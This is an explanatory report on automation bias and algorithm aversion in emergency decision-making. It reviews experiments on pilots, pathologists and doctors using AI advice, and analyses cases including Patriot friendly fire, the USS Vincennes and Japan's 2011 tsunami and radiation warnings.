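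Each system also needs an owner with the authority to change it. USGS could disconnect the Nevada stations, and Rijkswaterstaat can replace a faulty part or change the software. In Venice, the city's tide centre made forecasts but the national government controlled the gates, which made it easier for each to blame the other. During the automatic satellite manoeuvres of May 2024, each fleet had an owner, but nobody was responsible for their combined effect. Ownership is even less clear when a private company provides a public warning. *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026) notes that Google's Android phones can warn people in countries such as Venezuela, which has no national system. These alerts may save lives, but Venezuelan officials have no authority to change the trigger if they think it is wrong.

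## Automation bias: what experiments have measured

Most emergency tools leave a person to act on their advice, such as a dispatcher reading a prompt or a pilot with five seconds to follow a collision-avoidance instruction from TCAS. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how people respond to such advice by giving them an automated aid that is usually right and recording what they do when it is wrong. People often follow the bad advice, though in other experiments they often ignore good advice, and a measure that reduces one error can increase the other.

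### Weak and strong bias

In a 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. During a flood, a commission error could be ordering an evacuation on the system's advice despite a patrol's report of low water, and an omission error could be overlooking a rising gauge because no alarm has sounded.

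Jovchevski and colleagues count either error as bias only if there was contrary evidence that someone with the officer's expertise could have recognised. A reading doesn't count as such evidence if the screen's design or her workload meant she could reach it only with unreasonable effort.

They distinguish two forms. *Weak* bias is acting on the machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, without looking at the evidence against it. *Strong* bias is seeing that evidence and following the machine anyway. Their example of weak bias is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with computer support. On simple cases, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33 per cent and commission errors by 66 per cent, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong.

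Some errors fit neither form neatly. Experiments suggest that people sometimes look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. An eye-tracker would record that they had looked, although they know no more than someone who hadn't. The type of error matters for design because moving the patrol's report next to the model's forecast helps an officer who hasn't seen the report, but not one who has read it and trusts the model more.

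### What an aid adds and what it costs

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simplified flight simulation. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

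| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led each student to give about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong, so students did better with it overall. If those rates held, the aid would have stopped helping once it was wrong about more than a fifth of events. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one. On average, students caught about 35 per cent of wrong instructions, slightly fewer than the 40 per cent assumed in the earlier calculation about checking.

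Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The co-pilots had to work through 75 multiplication problems as well as monitor the display, so the test was harsher than a control room with a dedicated checker but fairly realistic for one where everyone is busy.

Professionals make these errors too, not only students with little at stake in a simulation. The 25 airline pilots in the 1998 experiment missed about 55 per cent of the events that the automation failed to flag. When a false engine-fire message appeared without the other signs of a fire, every pilot who received it shut the engine down. This was somewhat reasonable, since an airliner can fly on one engine and an ignored fire can destroy the aircraft. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, which is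 more worrying for accident investigators.

#### The engine-fire result

The field's best-known figures come from an earlier experiment cited by Jovchevski and colleagues. In it, 75 per cent of pilots shut down the wrong engine on the advice of an automated checklist, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional one.

The simulation described in *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) involved only twelve airline crews, four for each of three kinds of checklist. One group used paper, one used an electronic list on which they had to acknowledge each item, and one used an electronic list that marked completed items automatically. Just after take-off on the last flight, a fire warning lit up for nine seconds and both engines lost power. According to Mosier, the gauges showed the left engine recovering and the right one getting worse, while the electronic aids displayed an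 instruction to shut down the "fire damaged" engine, which would leave crews with the weaker one.

One of the four crews using paper checklists shut down the left engine, as did five of the eight crews using electronic ones. The familiar 25 per cent is therefore one crew, and the 75 per cent presumably refers to three of the four crews with the more automatic electronic list. If the type of checklist made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in four. All twelve crews landed safely, and an expert observer in the cockpit gave the crews with the more automatic electronic list the highest ratings for communication and decision-making.

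In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) drew a more modest conclusion from the percentages than later writers did. They suggested that making a checklist more automatic discourages crews from gathering information, and they extended that warning to crews who worked from memory. The result is a reasonable hint about how crews behave, and Skitka's larger experiments support it, but it doesn't provide an error rate that can be used for planning.

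### Saved effort or excess trust

Psychologists have two main explanations for automation bias. One is that people accept a machine's answer because doing so takes less mental effort than checking it. The other is that they trust the machine more than its record justifies. These explanations lead to different predictions about an officer who has the contrary evidence in front of her. If she was only saving effort, she should now reject the bad advice, because she has nothing left to look up. If she trusts the machine too much, she may still follow it.

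Effort alone may not explain why Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. The students who made the most errors were those who believed that the aid made them more accurate, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the task. One finding does seem to support the effort explanation, which is that the students didn't overrate the aid. They thought it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was right 94 per cent of the time.

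Skitka also writes that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the overall picture somewhat contradictory. But her table of correlations shows that students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors (the correlations are −0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions). If the table is right, there is no contradiction, and distrust protected students to some extent.

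The best evidence for excess trust comes from an experiment by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Players of a trust game studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated anyway, but 44 per cent did when they were given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. These players had already judged the other player themselves, so a wish to save effort can't explain the increase.

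Both explanations are probably true of different people and tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite earlier work by Skitka's group in which beliefs about computers strongly predicted compliance, but the contrary information in that work was easy to see. Skitka's group thinks attention and effort matter far more when such information is hard to find.

### Time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate beside each one. In both rounds, they had ten seconds per image for half the set and no time limit for the other half. The AI was accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

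Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias if a wrong AI figure moved an expert's first estimate from the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold used in genetic testing, to the wrong side.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
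| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Time pressure did not make the bias more common. But there were so few cases that the experiment could have missed a real change of four percentage points in either direction, which is large relative to a rate of 7 per cent.

The bias looked more severe under time pressure, where errors were 8.4 points larger. But that figure compares two groups of 19 cases whose errors varied widely, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference for significance. A rough test on their figures suggests that chance would produce a difference this large about one time in five. The increase in reliance is better established, because it draws on nearly all the estimates and is statistically significant. The experiment doesn't establish that relying more on a wrong figure makes the resulting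 error larger, though this is plausible.

There was also no sign that greater reliance was harmful on average. With the AI, the experts' error fell by 1.8 points without a time limit and by 3.1 points with one. The difference between these reductions wasn't significant either. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since every expert did the AI round second.

The 7 per cent figure is a share of all estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so it understates how often experts gave in when the AI was wrong and they had been right. It may also include ordinary inconsistency. An expert who estimates 27 per cent one day could easily estimate 23 per cent two weeks later without AI, and no group repeated the task unaided to measure how often that happens.

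Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. In the one described earlier, people accepted more wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds than when they had 25. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. Familiarity with the task may explain some of this. Pathologists routinely make this estimate at a glance, so 10 seconds is close to normal for them. A flood officer reading an unfamiliar evacuation plan would lose much more by being hurried. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those more confident in their unaided estimates.

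### Deference and the operator's own agency

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias is a moral problem as well as a source of mistakes, because it interferes with operators' ability to act on their own judgement. Suppose a radiologist sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a heavy smoker. He is confident that the edges and the smoking are both warning signs and judges that the patient needs more tests, but he discharges her because the software has labelled the nodule benign. He has acted against his own belief, so on one account of autonomy the action isn't fully his.

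They accept that this covers few cases. A radiologist acts consistently if he follows the software when he is unsure and believes it is better than he is. They offer a weaker argument for his case, that someone who keeps deferring as the software's errors accumulate is no longer revising his beliefs properly. A different argument is that if an employer requires a long written justification for every disagreement with the software, staff may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

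The pathology experiment is a problem for the first two arguments. Experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 cases. The AI was wrong in 38 of them, which Jovchevski and colleagues count as strong bias, and right in the other 29. The experts couldn't know at the time which cases were which, so if switching compromised their agency in the 38, it did so in the 29 as well. Either deferring wrongs the person who defers even when the AI is right, or the fault lies in something other than deferring.

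Another of their examples suggests a better test, which is whether someone ignored a specific reason to distrust the system in the case at hand. A loan officer knows that a scoring system has seen too few applicants with irregular earnings, but follows its rejection of one because the system is usually accurate. That is a fault whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan, so an organisation can look for it without knowing the outcome.

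Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that anyone who makes a life-and-death decision owes the people affected a reason specific to their case, and that "the system is usually right" isn't enough. This is persuasive for a doctor who has an hour to decide, but less so for a pilot whose collision-avoidance system contradicts the controller. At Überlingen, where this happened, the system's record and a rule settled in advance would have been the best reasons available. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves accept deference when checking would take unreasonably long. Their institutional argument applies more widely, but it concerns a wrong that employers do to operators.

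### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, which makes a wrong answer harder to spot than a wrong number on a gauge. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. One group received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the other received advice without those errors. The group given the errors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the other group. The doctors were free to disregard the advice, but their general training in AI did not protect them from the errors.

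Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found nearly the opposite problem. In an experiment published in 2026, they gave almost 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, and chose the right course of action no more often than a control group whose members used any method they liked, such as a search engine.

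Some users left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but did not include it in their answer. Testing the model alone would not have predicted either problem. A caller describing an emergency to an AI system may leave out just as much.

Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best available. Newer models make fewer mistakes and may ask better questions, which would help Bean's participants. They might not help Qazi's doctors, since people have less reason to look for errors as errors become rarer.

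### People who ignore good advice

In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants could stake their payment on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model. About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model. Only about a quarter of those who had watched it forecast and make mistakes did, even though it was more accurate than they were. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

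The aversion isn't universal. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 45 per cent of the way from their own estimate towards an algorithm's, compared with about 30 per cent for advice in general. When two estimates are independent and equally good, it is best to move halfway. By that standard, people under-use both kinds of advice. The pathologists gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own, which was about right on average, but they also gave it substantial weight when it was wrong.

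The Copenhagen trial is the most informative evidence on under-reliance in emergencies. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues (2021) ran Corti's software on about 169,000 emergency calls between September 2018 and the end of 2019. It flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. The software alerted the dispatcher in a random half of those calls and recorded the flag without showing it in the rest.

| | Alert shown | No alert shown |
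|---|---|---|
| Calls the software flagged | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. The results are consistent with anything from a slight harm to a gain of nearly seven points, so the trial doesn't show that alerts are useless. It does show that the software's accuracy was a poor guide to its benefit. Over all calls, the software detected 85 per cent of arrests and unaided dispatchers about 78 per cent. But in the calls the software flagged, dispatchers already recognised nine in ten arrests without its help, and the software also missed many of the arrests that dispatchers missed.

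That left 22 patients whose arrest went unrecognised although an alert was on the dispatcher's screen. About seven in eight alerts were false, so dispatchers had some reason to discount them. Under the cost-loss rule, if an alert means a one-in-eight chance of cardiac arrest, acting on it is right as long as acting needlessly causes less than an eighth of the harm that acting would prevent in a real arrest. Asking a few more questions about the patient's breathing almost certainly meets that condition.

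Doctors have also ignored good advice. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about 92 per cent, so the doctors would have done much better if they had adopted its answers.

### Combining people and machines

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, contrary to what many organisations assume. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions.

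In the pooled experiments, people and machines together did better than either alone when the people were better than the machine, apparently because they could tell when to accept its help. Adding a person made the result worse when the machine was better. Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models, and machines have since come to outperform people in many more tasks. If the pattern holds, having a person review every answer will reduce accuracy more often.

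Later work suggests that how doctors and AI are combined matters as much as their relative strength. Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 that set out where its own diagnosis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. Doctors scored 82 to 85 per cent with it, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first, and 75 per cent with conventional resources. They gained far more than those in Goh's study, but still did not outperform the AI alone, which scored about 90 per cent.

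The Swedish MASAI trial instead divided the work between software and radiologists. It enrolled more than 100,000 women. For a randomly chosen half, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. The other half had the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every image. Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with the software and did 44 per cent fewer readings. No group was screened by software alone, so the trial can't show whether the combination was better than the software by itself. The results do support the earlier case for concentrating human checks where the risk or uncertainty is greatest.

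### Remedies that take time during the emergency

**Deciding before seeing the advice.** Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that people accepted wrong advice less often when they had to commit to an answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Participants liked these arrangements least. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so deciding first can also lead to under-reliance. In Everett's experiment, it made little difference whether people decided before or after seeing the advice.

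A pilot with five seconds has no time to record a judgment first, but a flood officer with 15 minutes can take one minute to write down what she would do. A dispatcher could choose a category before the software displays its own, because she is already forming a view while the caller talks.

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two tools that prompt operators to reconsider an AI recommendation. A *reflection machine* prompts the operator with questions, such as what else could explain the findings. A *defeater* displays evidence against the recommendation, such as laboratory results that suggest a different diagnosis. They accept that reflection machines need at least some spare time, that people may learn to click through them, and that too many defeaters would overload the operator. They offer little evidence yet that either tool reduces errors.

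Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid and found no effect on either kind of error. Teaching students that they must verify each instruction didn't help significantly either. Explaining the machine's reasoning can even increase the bias, according to experiments cited by Jovchevski and colleagues.

One well-chosen piece of evidence against the recommendation could still work when time is short. An officer can read "Patrol reports water two metres below crest" in a second or two and, unlike with the prompt "Verify", learn something about the levee's current condition.

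### Remedies that organisations can prepare beforehand

One remedy for automation bias is to display the aid's confidence in its advice. This suits emergencies if the figure is accurate, because a percentage or coloured bar takes little time to read. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested it with pilots in simulated icing conditions. An aid diagnosed whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, which require opposite responses. Pilots who saw continuously updated confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only the aid's overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

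Vaccaro and colleagues, however, pooled experiments and found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that displaying it led people to follow the AI more when the AI was likely to be right, but did not make their joint decisions more accurate. Knowing that the machine is unsure helps only someone who has other information to use. The pilots had some because they could feel how the aircraft responded.

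**Training on machine failures.** Skitka taught one group of students about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. That group followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 in the group with ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. People told to doubt instructions can act on that warning when an instruction appears, but they have no prompt to do so when the machine fails to raise an alarm.

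In a 2008 experiment with a simulated life-support system, Elin Bahner and colleagues let some trainees experience a diagnostic aid's failures as well as hear about them. These trainees checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though some people still followed a wrong one. Such drills take no time during an emergency. For omission errors, a better protection may be to assign someone to check the gauges at set intervals, whatever the software displays.

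**Personal accountability.** In a student experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, people made fewer errors of omission and commission if they expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Being accountable only for tracking the target did not help, so a dispatch centre that judges staff on call length can't expect that to make them check prompts more carefully.

Mosier and colleagues told airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference, perhaps because pilots already know that they answer for their flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

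Most remedies for automation bias make people more sceptical, which is wrong for people who already ignore good advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. Their forecasts were then more accurate than those of people who had rejected the model. An agency could let officers move a recommended evacuation boundary by a street or two without giving reasons, and require reasons only for larger changes. Planners would have to set that margin before a flood, while they have time to test how it affects the results.

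## Disasters in which machine output was wrongly followed or wrongly set aside

In two military cases and two from Japan in March 2011, training, screen design and unclear responsibilities explain more of what went wrong than automation bias does, though automation bias is a tempting explanation once investigators know that the machine was wrong. Excessive reliance on an aid is harder to measure in a real disaster than in an experiment, where researchers choose when the aid will be wrong. Investigators first have to work out what the software displayed, what else people could have known and how long they had.

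### Patriot missiles in Iraq

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them, and a small crew decides whether to fire. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the jet began its descent, a symbol on the battery's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply, so they fired. The rules of engagement let them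 fire in self-defence without asking anyone.

The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The jet's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery couldn't try a second, unencrypted type of query because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and its own crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

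The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives less than 10 seconds. The inquiry and Hawley may have counted from different moments. Either way, the crew's best check was to wait, because the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the Tornado had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

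On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system's software classified the jet as a ballistic missile. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that investigators traced the shooting to operators at two batteries. A second battery is a weak check on the first if both run the same software and can make the same mistake.

#### A rare error among 41,000 flights

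The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties.

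That rate is very low, but Iraq fired so few missiles that two of the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, with all else unchanged, the share would have been 2 in 902, or about 0.2 per cent. The Board likewise says that largely automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack and was a poor match for this war.

The overall figure also combines two kinds of warning with different records. The software classified ten of the 11 targets as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. The other target, the only supposed anti-radiation missile that US crews engaged, was the Tornado. A crew could have good reason to trust a ballistic missile classification without having a similar record to support an anti-radiation missile classification.

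#### Bias or training?

Hawley traces the shootings to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training and procedures didn't reflect this. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its units developed a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. The Army put inexperienced people in key posts and trained them through rote drills. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army acknowledged that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

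Hawley calls the result automation bias, though he warns against blaming crews too much for doing what the Army had trained them to do. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' stricter definition, the crew that shot down the Tornado may not have been biased, because they had hardly any contrary evidence to overlook. US Central Command's investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules, according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Army's doctrine called for too much trust in the system, and the crew followed it.

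Hawley's account calls for caution because the general who asked for the study had already complained of "absolute trust in automation" among operators, which makes it unsurprising that the study found some. But a later test supports his account. The Army had upgraded the software and added a coordination centre to give units a fuller view of the airspace. These changes did not make up for the crews' lack of expertise. The crews had not met their training objectives before the test, and Hawley writes that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still all too frequent.

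### Aegis and the USS *Vincennes*

The US Navy's Aegis system has much the same functions as Patriot, including a mode in which it fires unless a person stops it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that the Army and Navy used the two systems differently. The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode.

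A 1991 training manual warns crews not to rely on IFF, but it also tells them to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the right reply doesn't come. The Patriot crew did something close to this. An organisation can therefore prefer human judgement and still be quick to fire.

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's reports with the ship's data tapes.

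| | What Captain Will Rogers heard | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | An F-14 fighter, from a military IFF code | The airliner sent only a non-military code |
| Height | Falling fast | Rising steadily, to 13,500 feet |
| Route | Off the airway, moving to attack | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, 3 or 4 miles from its centre |

The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed his IFF query at the airport, and the query didn't follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. The error over height is harder to explain, because the petty officer who kept reporting a descent had a display in front of him that would have shown the aircraft climbing. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is certain of what is happening misreads evidence that doesn't fit. Intelligence had warned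 of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airport.

Rogers had the authority to fire and used his own judgement. When his air-defence adviser wanted to shoot at 20 miles, he held off because the aircraft was giving out no radar signals. He learned of the threat four or five minutes before he fired, but his attention was on the gunboats and a jammed gun, and his final decision took less than a minute. The large screens he was watching could not show the aircraft's height. His adviser's console showed the correct height, but the adviser never looked at it because he trusted the men making the reports.

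The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much that mistake mattered. General George Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal, and formally censured the adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was closing on him and ignoring warnings. The Secretary of Defense ordered the censure withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, so nobody can say what a correct report would have changed. But checking the report would have taken only a glance, so lack of time doesn't excuse the failure to check it.

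Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe's review contradicts this: Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and its sensors did not clearly rule out an F-14. Its data on height and position were accurate, but the crew had to infer the rest. Automation bias is therefore a poor explanation. Apart from the stray code, the crew erred by trusting one another over the system's data. Crowe's main technical recommendation was to show vital data on the large screens, including whether a contact was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Navy also planned psychological testing for Aegis operators.

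#### The *Gettysburg* in 2024

An Aegis crew made a similar mistake on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after taking it for a Houthi cruise missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. A second missile from the ship passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

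This time the ship's IFF and the data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch didn't know that the IFF was down. They were also out of touch with the rest of their carrier group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that preceded the Houthi attack.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the carrier group learned of the mistake. A military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on the supposed missile, and then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but nobody gave an order. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser as one of the causes, meaning that colleagues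 did not step in when they saw a mistake. Having several sailors check each contact is a safeguard only if at least one of them is willing to contradict the others.

### Japan's first tsunami warning on 11 March 2011

Unlike Aegis crews, who could look at the data behind a report, people on Japan's north-east coast had only the figure that officials gave them. The Japan Meteorological Agency issues the country's tsunami warnings, and mayors order evacuations. The agency's software estimates an earthquake's position and magnitude, then finds the closest match in a database of tsunamis simulated beforehand.

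The earthquake began at 2.46 p.m., and the agency sent its first warning three minutes later, based on a magnitude of 7.9. The true magnitude was 9.0, which means the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as estimated. The quick method measures fairly rapid vibrations, but the largest earthquakes release much of their extra energy in slower ones, so the estimate stops rising at around magnitude 8. A better measure normally takes about 15 minutes, but the shaking had exceeded the range of most of the Japanese instruments it needed.

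| Forecast height | Iwate | Miyagi | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.49 p.m. | 3 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| 3.14 p.m. | 6 m | 10 m or more | 6 m |
| 3.30 p.m. | 10 m or more | 10 m or more | 10 m or more |
| Highest reading at a tide gauge | Over 8.5 m | Over 8.6 m | Over 9.3 m |

The real waves were higher than the gauges could record, and in Iwate the water ran up slopes to about 40 metres above sea level. The agency raised its forecast at 3.14 after offshore buoys detected a large wave. At Miyako in Iwate, the sea reached the gauge's highest reading at 3.26, when the forecast was still 6 metres. Power cuts kept many people from hearing the later figures.

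The ground shook for several minutes over a huge area, as it does in a giant earthquake, which was one early clue that the estimate of 7.9 was too low. But according to the agency's own review, staff had been expecting an earthquake of roughly magnitude 8 off Miyagi, so 7.9 looked right. The crew of the *Vincennes* had likewise been expecting an F-14, but unlike the agency's staff, they had a correct reading in front of them. The agency's staff could not wait for one with the waves about half an hour away.

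#### How people responded

The tsunami killed most of the more than 18,000 people who died or went missing. Japanese officials later interviewed 870 survivors from the three prefectures. About 57 per cent had left as soon as the shaking stopped, 31 per cent had done something else first, and 11 per cent had moved only when the water was close. These figures probably overstate how promptly people left, because they exclude people who died after waiting too long. They also don't show how many people would have left sooner if the first forecast had been 10 metres.

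Sea walls 10 metres high protected Taro, a district of Miyako, so anyone behind them who heard the forecast of 3 metres had a sensible reason to feel safe, but the water came over the walls. The agency also announced a first wave of 20 cm at one port. It concluded in its review that such reports, as well as the low forecast, may have led some people to delay or stop evacuating.

The first message correctly gave the most serious category, "major tsunami warning", and only its predicted wave heights were wrong. People who deferred to the category and ran were safer than people who compared the predicted height with the height of their seawall. In March 2013 the agency therefore changed its practice. If an earthquake may exceed magnitude 8 and its size is still uncertain, the agency now assumes the largest earthquake considered possible in that area, and its first warning describes the expected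 waves as "huge" or "high" without giving metres. It adds heights in metres once it has a reliable magnitude. It also stopped reporting the height of the first wave when that wave is small compared with the waves it expects.

The new wording removes false precision, but assuming the worst will cause more needless evacuations. Under the cost-loss rule, that tradeoff is worthwhile on this coast, where leaving takes an afternoon and staying can be fatal. It would be less worthwhile if repeated false alarms led people to stay.

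### The SPEEDI radiation maps

The tsunami also cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and over the next few days three reactors melted down. Japan had spent decades developing SPEEDI, a computer system for such an emergency. It combines a weather forecast with data on how much radioactive material a plant is releasing, and maps where the material will go and what dose people will receive.

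The data on releases never arrived because the system meant to supply them failed when the plant lost power. Operators instead assumed a release of one unit an hour and produced maps from the first afternoon. The maps showed the direction of a plume but not its strength. The government ordered people to leave circular zones around the plant, with a radius of 3 km on the evening of 11 March and 20 km by the next evening.

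Thousands of people from the town of Namie went north-west to its Tsushima district, about 30 km from the plant. On 15 March the wind carried the largest release over land in that direction, and rain and snow brought it down on the district. Most of the evacuees moved on that day, so the dose each received depended on when they left.

No agency was clearly responsible for the maps. The science ministry was in charge of the system, the nuclear safety agency ordered its own runs, and on 16 March the ministry began treating the work as the job of a third body, the Nuclear Safety Commission. Some maps reached the prime minister's office early on 12 March with a note that they were based on assumed releases, and officials did not show them to the prime minister. Fukushima's prefectural government received dozens by email and deleted most of them. The science ministry had maps sent to the US military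 on 14 March, but the Japanese public did not see any until 23 March.

#### Were the maps good enough to use?

The two main official inquiries disagreed. The government's investigation committee concluded that even maps based on an assumed release could have helped towns decide when to leave and in which direction. Japan's parliamentary commission concluded that, without real data on releases, the maps were too inaccurate to base the first evacuations on.

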